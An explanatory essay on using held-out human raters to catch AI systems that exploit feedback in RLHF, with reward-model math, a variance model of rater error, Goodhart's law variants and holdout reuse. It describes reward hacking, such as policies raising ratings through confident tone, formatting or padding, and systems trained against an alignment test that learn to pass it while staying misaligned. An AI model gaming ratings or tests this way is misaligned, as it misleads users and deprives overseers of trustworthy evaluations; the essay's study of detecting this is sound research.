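# Held-out human raters as a check on AI systems that exploit feedback

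## How systems learn from raters, and what can be held out

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems train them partly on human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more common. This works only as far as the ratings track quality. A system exploits feedback when it raises its ratings without a matching rise in quality. Machine learning developers routinely set some data aside for testing, to catch models that do well only on the data that trained them. They can do the same with people by keeping some raters out of training and asking these held-out raters to judge the finished system.

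A simple case is a system that learns to give confident, well-formatted answers, whether or not they are right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hid the instruction from crowdworkers. The researchers then compared the errors the crowdworkers reported with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more confident.

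Raters also tend to favour formatted answers. On Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, users see two anonymous answers and vote for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of these votes. After adjusting for other formatting and for which model wrote the answer, they found that one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or about 11% after also adjusting for length and vocabulary. This is only an association, and bold type may well be more common in better-organized answers. But the platform's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), says that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. People also may not know what they are rewarding. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI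 answers with the ratings they then gave. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it had asked about.

Training can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) suggests for turns of phrase. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, people chose the structured one 65.5% of the time, while models trained or prompted to stand in for people chose it 89.5% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure amplification. The evidence on confidence is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that training on human feedback raises assertiveness, but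 they call this finding preliminary.

### From comparisons to a trained model

AI systems usually learn from raters through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with a language model that had learned to predict internet text, and trained it to imitate answers written by about 40 hired contractors before they trained it on ratings.

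The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. People whose judgments shape a system in this way are its training raters.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For each pair, the training procedure minimizes this loss:

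$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the response the rater preferred, *y_l* the other response, and *r* the reward model's score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the function σ, applied to the difference between the two scores, gives the probability that a rater would prefer *y_w*. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the loss therefore tends to raise the scores of preferred responses relative to the alternatives. The formula has no term for whether a response is true or who rated it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard approach amounts to assuming a single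 user whose preferences are the average of everyone's.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. People don't have to see any of these responses. The reward model's output is a proxy score, a stand-in for the true quality that the ratings are meant to measure. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's responses and training a new reward model on them.

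A policy that chases the score without restraint can drift into kinds of text that no rater ever judged, where the reward model's numbers mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

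The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model π_ref, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own responses. A response that has become four times as probable enters that average as log 4, or about 1.39. The constant β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which true quality stalls or falls as the policy is trained further to raise a proxy score. But KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so the penalty does little to prevent a change of tone that adds little divergence and earns a good score, whether or not the answers have improved.

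In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding responses among the typical products of overoptimization. He distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting because in overoptimization the metric itself was never quite right. Wang and colleagues describe the same structure without human raters, where another AI model supplies the ratings or a program checks the final answer, and they name surface features such as length as the most common target.

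Best-of-*n* selection is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, and it leaves the policy itself unchanged. The policy writes *n* responses to the same prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. With *n* = 16, the selected response falls on average at about the 94th percentile of the policy's ordinary output, as ranked by the reward model; with *n* = 100, it falls at about the 99th. If all 16 responses are equally accurate and differ only in how confident they sound, and the reward model has learned to favor confident wording, selection returns the most confident response every time, which raises the proxy score without changing accuracy.

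### The ordinary tools of validation

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, and developers usually divide these examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and they keep the test set for a final estimate of performance. This division exposes overfitting, in which the model learns accidental patterns in its training examples, so it keeps improving on them while it gets worse on new ones.

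Early stopping means ending training when performance on the validation set stops improving. In cross-validation, developers split the data into several parts, train a model on all but one part, test it on the omitted part, repeat this for each part and average the results. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose outputs developers combine, usually by averaging, to reduce the effect of any one model's peculiarities.

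RLHF already uses some of these tools. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They fixed this by treating each ranking as one unit. In the imitation stage, validation loss showed overfitting after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the model's reward-model scores and people's ratings. They therefore trained for 16 passes and chose the final version by its reward-model score on validation prompts. That check used new prompts but judged the responses by a standard the reward model had learned from the training raters.

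*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice in language research, states that how developers split their data determines which kind of generalization they measure, and that random splits can give optimistic estimates. Choosing a split is harder than usual for feedback data because every record links a prompt, two or more responses and a person.

### Prompts, judgments, people and pools

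Holding out prompts is the most familiar option. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) describes a strict version that removes from the final set every pair whose prompt also occurs in the training, validation or test data, ignoring capitals and spacing. This leaves 22,561 of 24,806 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split their prompts by user ID, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and held-out data. But those IDs belonged to the prompt writers, so the same contractors could still judge answers in both sets.

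A second option is to hold out individual judgments at random, but this usually leaves the same people in both the training and test sets. If a random tenth of all judgments goes into the test set, a rater who gave only ten has about a one in ten billion chance of having all of them land there. The MultiPref dataset, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, has four judgments on each comparison from a pool of 227 people. A random test set of 2,000 comparisons would therefore contain about 8,000 judgments, or 35 per person, and nearly all the people who gave them would also have contributed to training. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), which studies how well models predict particular raters, deliberately creates overlap by filling its training set until every rater appears in it at least once. The overlap is a defect in a check on feedback exploitation, because a system that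 has learned the tastes of 227 people will satisfy those same tastes in the test.

Barreto and colleagues formally distinguish generalization to new judgments by known raters from generalization to people outside the training group. They also prove a bound on the gap between measured and true error. This bound can shrink to zero only if the number of raters grows, however many judgments each one supplies.

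Holding out people requires a rater-disjoint split, in which no person contributes to both the training data and the held-out data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) recommended this for language datasets after finding that some models did worse on examples from workers whose work was not in the training data. The split depends on records of who judged what, which are often missing. Zilinskas and colleagues, for example, could not account for people who voted more than once. The split also fails if the system learns from the held-out people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides users into equal "seen" and "unseen" groups, then adapts the reward model to each unseen user with a small sample of that user's choices. This is sensible for personalization, but the unseen users are no longer held-out raters once their choices have adjusted the reward model.

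A test can hold out raters and still reuse the prompts a system was trained on. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individual Reddit users would judge the behaviour described in a post, and they split the same data in three ways. Accuracy was about 86% when they held out random verdicts, about 85% when they held out people, and between 65% and 71% when they held out posts. About 70% of all verdicts went the same way, so on new posts the models did no better than a constant guess. Other people's verdicts on a post probably reveal most of what a new person will say about it. Training a chatbot is a different task from predicting moral verdicts, but there too, testing with new people and old prompts can make results look much better than they should. Henderson and colleagues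 could not hold out both people and posts without discarding large portions of their data, because so many people had commented on so many posts.

A team that recruits new raters for the check can avoid this by also giving them new prompts. It has to collect new judgments anyway, because existing ones are about answers from earlier versions of the system, and whatever the policy learned to exploit will show up in the answers it writes after training.

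The last option is to hold out a whole pool of people, with its own recruitment and instructions. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), shows why this differs from adding more individuals. Some disagreement between raters comes from stable personal traits and some from inconsistency; one study the survey cites found that raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. But background and working conditions also matter. For example, members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and unclear guidelines or a different rating scale can shift the results. New raters from the same source may share the training raters' habits. Ouyang and colleagues hired their held-out labelers through the same vendors as their training labelers. MultiPref would allow a sharper test, since two of its four judgments on each comparison come from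 subject experts and two from crowdworkers.

Whether a split can reveal an error depends on how widely raters share it. An individual error is one rater's taste, slip or noise. A group error is common to one pool, perhaps because everyone in it read the same instructions. A shared error is one that nearly all raters make.

| Held out | What is new in the test | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
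|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The questions | Success confined to familiar questions | Errors of the raters, if the same people judge |
| Individual judgments | Particular ratings | Fitting to one-off slips and noise | Raters' stable tastes, group errors, shared errors |
| People | Raters from the same pool | Exploitation of individual tastes | Group errors, shared errors |
| Whole pools | Recruitment, instructions, background | Exploitation of group errors | Shared errors |

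One question for anyone who uses held-out raters as a check is how much of the improvement that training raters see is also seen by held-out raters. The transfer fraction is the gain measured by held-out raters divided by the gain measured by training raters. If training raters prefer the new system to the old one 70% of the time and held-out raters prefer it 62% of the time, the gains over an even split are 20 and 12 points, so the transfer fraction is 12/20, or 0.6.

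The other question is whether the transferred gain reflects better answers. If most people trust a confident tone, fresh raters will reward it about as much as the training raters did, and the transfer fraction will be close to 1 even if the answers are no more accurate than before. Answering this question requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same impressions. Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves, which is possible for factual claims but much harder for advice.

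## What a fresh rater can and cannot reveal in theory

A simple model of a rating shows how much each kind of check can catch. Suppose that the score *r* a person gives a response is the sum of four parts:

$$r = q + b + c + u$$

Here *q* is the response's true quality, *b* the shared error, *c* the group error of this rater's pool, and *u* the rater's individual error. The four vary independently across responses, and each is normally distributed with mean zero. A positive *q* therefore means the response is better than average, and a positive *b* means people in general overrate it.

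Errors matter here only if they differ between responses, as when a rater is harsher with short answers. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer who adds the same constant to every response still ranks them correctly. A rater who is equally harsh with every response therefore does no damage.

Now let *k* raters from one pool score each of *n* responses to a prompt, and let the developer keep the response with the highest mean score. The raters have *b* and *c* in common, so averaging their scores leaves both errors intact. It shrinks only the individual error, and the variance of the mean score is

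$$S = \mathrm{var}(q) + \mathrm{var}(b) + \mathrm{var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{var}(u)}{k}$$

The winning response scores high partly because it is good and partly because the errors happened to favor it. If quality and error are normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's lead, on average, in proportion to its variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this rule for a score made of quality plus independent noise. If the winner scores *g* above average, its expected quality is *g* × var(*q*)/*S* above average, where *q* is quality and *S* is the variance of the score.

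A fresh rater from the same pool makes the same shared and group errors but a new individual error, which had no influence on the selection and averages out to zero. A rater from another pool also makes a different group error. These differences determine what share of the gain each kind of rater will find.

| Who measures the gain | What they still count | Share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
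| Training raters | *q*, *b*, *c*, *u* | 1 |
| Fresh raters, same pool | *q*, *b*, *c* | [var(*q*) + var(*b*) + var(*c*)] / *S* |
| Raters from another pool | *q*, *b* | [var(*q*) + var(*b*)] / *S* |
| An independent measure of quality | *q* | var(*q*) / *S* |

The two middle rows are transfer fractions, and the last row is the real share. None of them depends on the number of responses, *n*, because choosing from more responses increases every gain by the same factor. The proportions also hold for an ideal version of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This raises the average score by *S*/β and average quality by var(*q*)/β, so the real share is again var(*q*)/*S*.

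### A worked example

Let the variances be 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error, 0.25 for group error and 1 for individual error, so that gains are in standard deviations of true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that the best of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies on average *M_n* standard deviations above the mean, where *M_n* is at most the square root of 2 log *n*. For 16 responses, *M_n* is about 1.77. With four raters per response, the variance of the mean score, *S*, is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41, so the proxy gain is about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50.

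| Raters per response | Proxy gain | Seen by fresh raters, same pool | Seen by another pool | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 1.86 (64%) | 1.60 (55%) | 1.07 (36%) |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.19 (87.5%) | 1.87 (75%) | 1.25 (50%) |
| Very many | 2.34 | 2.34 (100%) | 2.00 (86%) | 1.34 (57%) |

Adding training raters raises the real gain from 1.07 to 1.34. The difference between the proxy gain and the gain that fresh raters from the same pool see falls from 1.07 to zero, but the difference between the proxy gain and the real gain falls only from 1.86 to 1.00. The inflation that fresh raters miss grows from 0.80 to 1.00 because, with less individual noise in the scores, selection acts more strongly on everything that remains, including the errors the whole pool shares.

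For the same reason, we can't infer much from a high transfer fraction about how much of the transferred gain is real. In this example, 57% of the gain that fresh raters from the same pool see is real, whether one person or a thousand scored each response. For raters from another pool, the figure is 67%.

When a developer runs both checks with four raters per response, the first drop, from 100% to 87.5%, measures individual error, and the further drop to 75% measures group error. The remaining 75% combines quality and shared error, which no number of additional ratings can separate. If quality had a variance of 0.5 and shared error a variance of 1, instead of the reverse, every group of raters would report the same gains, but the real gain would be 0.62 instead of 1.25. The raters could report these gains even if the responses didn't differ in quality at all. *JABER* (2026), a method for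 checking labels made by people and AI models, starts from the same ambiguity, that judges who agree may be right or may share a bias.

### What the variances look like in practice

Measurement researchers already estimate part of this decomposition for other purposes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how appropriately second-language learners express themselves, divides the variance of human ratings into 0.871 for differences between responses, 0.145 for raters' general harshness or leniency, and 0.391 for the rest. General harshness doesn't affect which response wins, so the reliability of a single rater is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69, and that of the mean of three raters is 0.87.

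These reliabilities are the transfer fractions the model predicts for fresh raters from the same pool. Someone who selected responses by one rater's scores should expect fresh raters to confirm about 69% of the gain, and someone who used three should expect 87%. But the 0.871 reliability covers everything the raters agreed on, including any shared errors. The word "reliability" can mislead here because it refers to consistency between raters, not accuracy.

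Group error is harder to estimate because doing so requires several pools of raters. The tutorial shows how easily a calculation can leave it out. For a panel of three AI models acting as raters, reliability is 0.93 if the three represent capable models in general, and 0.98 if only these three models' judgments are of interest. The higher figure counts the panel's peculiarities as part of what is being measured. A developer does much the same by treating one vendor's raters as the standard.

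*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that annotation conditions change raters' state while they work, and that this distorts their labels. If everyone in a pool works under the same conditions, they may all develop the same errors. Fresh raters working under those conditions would then agree with the distorted labels, while raters working under different conditions might not.

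The model also requires a scale with equal steps, which win rates don't have. Suppose training raters prefer the new system 95% of the time and held-out raters prefer it 90% of the time. In percentage points above an even split, the gains are 45 and 40, so the transfer fraction is 40/45, or 0.89. On the Bradley–Terry scale that reward models use, the gains are 2.94 and 2.20, so the fraction is 0.75. Win rates near 100% therefore make transfer look better than it is.

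A reward model also makes errors that don't reflect any rater's judgment. If a developer divides the gain seen by held-out raters by the gain in reward-model score, these errors lower the ratio, as the training raters' particular tastes do, and the developer may wrongly blame those tastes. The developer could separate the two causes by asking the training raters to judge the new responses.

### The optimizer's curse

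Decision analysts knew about the simplest form of this problem long before RLHF. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. With three options that are all worth zero, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that amount.

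The disappointment shrinks when one option is truly better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in the simulation. When the options' true values lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equal options.

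The three equal options correspond to responses of equal quality whose ratings differ only because of individual error. Fresh raters would correctly measure no gain, so held-out raters work perfectly in this case.

The standard remedy is to use Bayes' rule to shrink high estimates toward what was plausible beforehand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this form of the problem the easiest to beat because this correction is available. In the model, multiplying the proxy gain of 2.50 by var(*q*)/*S* gives the real gain of 1.25, but a developer must know the variance of the shared error to do this. A developer who judges error only by how much raters in the pool disagree would instead multiply by 0.875 and get 2.19, the same figure that fresh raters from that pool would have given.

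### How quality can stall or fall

In the model so far, more selection always improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the true score must keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments, which used a gold judge in place of people, the true score rose and then fell. At least one assumption must therefore be wrong, and the candidates are that the errors are normally distributed and that they are independent of quality.

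An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can remove the benefit of selecting responses by score. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. Among responses that score above a very high threshold, average quality then approaches the average for all responses, because a very high score is far more likely to come from an exceptional error than from an exceptional response. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

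Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the cases in between for best-of-*n* selection when quality has a maximum. With normal errors, the quality of the selected response approaches that maximum as *n* grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, although this may take a very large *n*. In their simulations, quality still showed no decline at 512 responses under one of the milder heavy-tailed distributions.

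Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the scores of the starting model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score, however high, while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time but very occasionally writes a response with an enormous score. Best-of-*n* selection is less vulnerable because it needs a huge number of attempts to find a response that rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the score best-of-*n* can reach grows only as a power of log *n*.

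Whether held-out raters would notice the overrating depends on which error has the heavy tail. If it is the individual error, the winning response is one that a single training rater wildly overrated. Fresh raters find it ordinary, and the transfer fraction falls toward zero. If it is the shared error, everyone wildly overrates the winning response. Fresh raters then confirm nearly the whole gain, and the transfer fraction approaches 1 even though quality has returned to where it started.

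It isn't clear how often this happens. A rating on a seven-point scale can be wrong by at most six points, so heavy tails are mainly a concern for reward models, whose scores usually have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on problems with checkable answers, using pools of 32 responses per prompt. Selecting from the top of the ranking rarely failed, and only in code generation. But pools that small could not have shown a decline that begins at several hundred responses.

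A high correlation between scores and quality does not rule out the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Best-of-16 selection is narrower than that, since it keeps one response in 16, or about 6%.

### Errors that go with low quality

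Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues observed has a different cause. They propose that error and quality depend on each other, so the features that earn an undeserved score may also make a response worse. For example, a response written in a confident tone may leave out warnings that the reader needed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the formula for normal distributions. Let *e* be the total error in the mean score. For each point of proxy gain, quality changes by

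$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(q) + \mathrm{cov}(q,e)}{\mathrm{var}(q) + \mathrm{var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(q,e)}$$

The denominator is the variance of the score, which is always positive. Quality therefore falls only if the covariance is below −var(*q*), which is possible only when the error varies more than quality does. In the worked example with four raters, the total error has a variance of 1, the same as quality, so no correlation between them could make quality fall.

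A stronger error can make quality fall as the score rises. With a variance of 1 for quality, 4 for error and a correlation of −0.75 between them, the covariance is −1.5 and quality falls by a quarter of a point for every point the score rises. If fresh raters share all of that error, they will report the full gain, with a transfer fraction of 1, while the responses get worse. This may be more likely late in training or on easy questions, where a capable model's answers differ little in quality but a good deal in style.

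Errors can also depend on quality without any correlation between the two. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores for right and wrong answers. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the best of a few responses is usually right, but the best of many is usually a wrong answer from the far end of the spread. The paper gives a rough formula for the crossover:

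$$n^\star = e^{(d/s)^2/2}$$

Here *d* is how much higher correct answers score on average, and *s* is how much larger the standard deviation of the scores is for wrong answers. If *d* is one point and *s* is half a point, the crossover comes at about 7 responses. If *s* is only a quarter of a point, the crossover comes at about 3,000. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for quality on a continuous scale, where errors that are largest for poor responses can make selection worse than a random choice. In one simulated case where selection failed, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

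Whether fresh raters would help here depends on why the scores for wrong answers vary so much. If raters disagree about each wrong answer, and the top-scoring one happened to convince its particular raters, new raters will often notice that it is wrong. If the scores vary because some wrong answers convince nearly everybody, new raters will usually be convinced too.

Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Raters judge very good and very bad responses perfectly but make large errors about those in the middle, so the highest scores go to middling responses that were overrated. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the eventual gain is zero. That seems too low, because the theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that selection will still favor the best responses within the middle band. But the gain can't grow beyond the top of that band,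 however many responses the developer samples.

### Kinds of Goodhart's law

All of these are versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The worked example is a case of *regressional* Goodhart, in which anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable.

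*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to unusual cases in which the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. One example is an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above the range it was built for. Gao and colleagues consider this the main reason for the decline in their experiments. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length even when answers become absurdly long.

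*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing the quality it normally tracks. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

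This classification describes how a measure fails, but whether a held-out rater can catch the failure depends on who else would make the same mistake. A reward model may give a high score to repetitive nonsense, which any human reader will object to. The same extremal mechanism can also produce a technical argument too long for anyone to follow, and new readers can't judge that any better than the original ones. Among causal failures, padding fools a fresh rater if that rater also takes length as a sign of effort. An adversarial policy might learn the weaknesses of particular raters, which fresh raters could expose, or weaknesses that almost everyone has.

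### Is this a generalization problem at all?

Lambert's distinction between overoptimization and overfitting amounts to an objection to validation with held-out raters in general. In overfitting, Lambert writes, performance on the training and held-out data measures the same task, so comparing the two exposes the failure. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at earning the proxy score, but that score no longer tracks the true goal. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert adds that the improvement also appears on the validation set, and concludes: "It isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem."

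He is clearly right about validation with new prompts. A policy that has learned to sound confident will sound confident on new questions too, and the same reward model will reward it again. Wahi describes a similar case from a production system in which an AI judge checked explanations of defects. A revised prompt led the system to adopt vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. More test cases scored by the same judge would probably have shown the same rise in the pass rate.

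Developers sample raters as well as prompts. The training raters are a sample of the people who might have judged the responses, and their mean score differs from the whole pool's mean by the average of their individual errors. A policy that exploits those errors has overfitted, because it has fitted the peculiarities of a finite sample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and Gao and colleagues, describe overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample and the goal is performance in general. On this view, the same failure can be both a measurement problem and a generalization problem.

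Group error fits the same description, except that the sample is made up of rater pools and usually contains only one. A policy that satisfies one vendor's raters but disappoints another's has failed to generalize. With shared error, however, every possible rater is wrong in the same way, so no choice of sample can reveal the error and Lambert's objection holds completely.

In the same decomposition, with one rater per response, individual and group error make up 71% of the inflation (the difference between the proxy gain and the real gain). Held-out raters from another pool would detect that part. The share falls to half with four raters and to a third with very many. These percentages depend on the variances in the example, but the trend does not. As a developer trains on more raters, more of the remaining inflation is the kind Lambert describes.

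Lambert's own material is consistent with this reply. He lists reward models that overfit their training data, a failure to generalize, among the sources of error in RLHF. He also illustrates overoptimization with an experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data. Improvements on one eventually stopped carrying over to the other.

Deciding what the ratings should measure is harder. Lambert describes the true goal as actual user satisfaction. If that is the goal, a preference that nearly all users have, such as a liking for tidy formatting, is not an error, and the corresponding part of *b* belongs in *q*. Held-out raters who resemble the users then measure the goal almost directly, and the difference between hired contractors and users is a group error that such raters can detect. If the goal is correct answers, a wrong answer is an error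 even if it pleases everyone. Gao and colleagues note that their own experiments leave out this mismatch between what people choose and what they want. Wahi recommends that any study with an independent evaluation state what that evaluation measures, and a test with fresh raters measures what those raters approve of.

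## How many held-out raters are needed, and how often they can be used

Held-out raters cost money that a developer could spend on training raters instead. The reason to hold some back is that a test loses much of its value once developers train a system to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using imperfect measures of good behavior in training, retells a numerical example that Matt MacDermott gave in March 2025.

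Suppose 10% of a team's ideas for training an AI system produce an aligned system, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. The team has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. But a small change to a misaligned system that fails the test is enough to make it pass.

The team could pick an idea at random, train a system, and, if it fails the test, discard it and try another idea. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Alternatively, the team could penalize failure on the test during training. That would probably turn misaligned systems that fail into misaligned systems that pass, and the chance that a passing system is aligned would stay at about 10%. MacDermott notes that only the 50% follows mathematically,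 since the 10% depends on how training changes the system.

He compares this to looking for a French speaker who deserves a million pounds. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but announcing the sentence on a poster beforehand will attract people who have looked up the translation.

Rejecting systems that fail a test helps only to the extent that the test distinguishes aligned systems from misaligned ones. In MacDermott's limiting case, 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, so a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Held-out raters are an even weaker test for errors they share with the training raters, because they can't detect those errors.

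A published reply to MacDermott argues that keeping a test out of training isn't always the better choice. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

Here *A* means that the system is aligned and *T* that it passes the test, and every term depends on the training method. In MacDermott's example the first ratio on the right is 9 and the second is 1/9, which gives even odds. Training on the test lowers the first ratio, perhaps to 1, but it may also raise the second, because a system that learns to look aligned may become more aligned. If the first ratio fell to 1, the test would be useless, but training on it would still be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to more than 50%. If the first ratio fell only to 3, a share above 25%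 would be enough. The reply adds that retraining is expensive. Only 18% of the systems in the example pass, so the team would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes.

The same trade-off applies to raters. In the previous section's worked example, going from one training rater per response to four raised the real gain from 1.07 to 1.25. A developer who holds the extra raters out of training gives up some quality but learns more about how good the resulting system is.

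The reply also objects to treating attempts as independent. A team's ideas all come from the same people with the same background knowledge, so the ideas may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A system that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one system failed before it, the chance is 10%, and if two failed, it is about 1%. A team that keeps trying until something passes will end up with an aligned system 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Similarly, a developer who retrains a rejected system with the same raters and instructions may get the same exploit again, and should trust a pass on the sixth attempt much less than a pass on the first.

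*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a measure kept for evaluation is most useful when it fails in different cases from the measures used in training. By that argument, holding out raters from a different pool is better than holding out more raters from the pool used in training.

### How reuse spoils a holdout

Developers rarely use a validation set the way MacDermott's team does. As he acknowledges, developers look at earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. Every such decision leaks a little information about the validation set into the system. If a developer shows a panel of held-out raters ten versions and continues from the one they like best, the panel has influenced the system even though nobody trained on its ratings. Using the panel to decide when to stop training has the same effect.

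Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 features of random noise and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined them into a classifier. No classifier can beat 50% on such data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because it combined 500 features that each had a tiny accidental correlation with the holdout labels.

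A developer could overfit to a panel of raters by testing hundreds of small changes in tone and layout and keeping those the panel likes. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, the analyst would still be using the same data to choose the features and to test the result.

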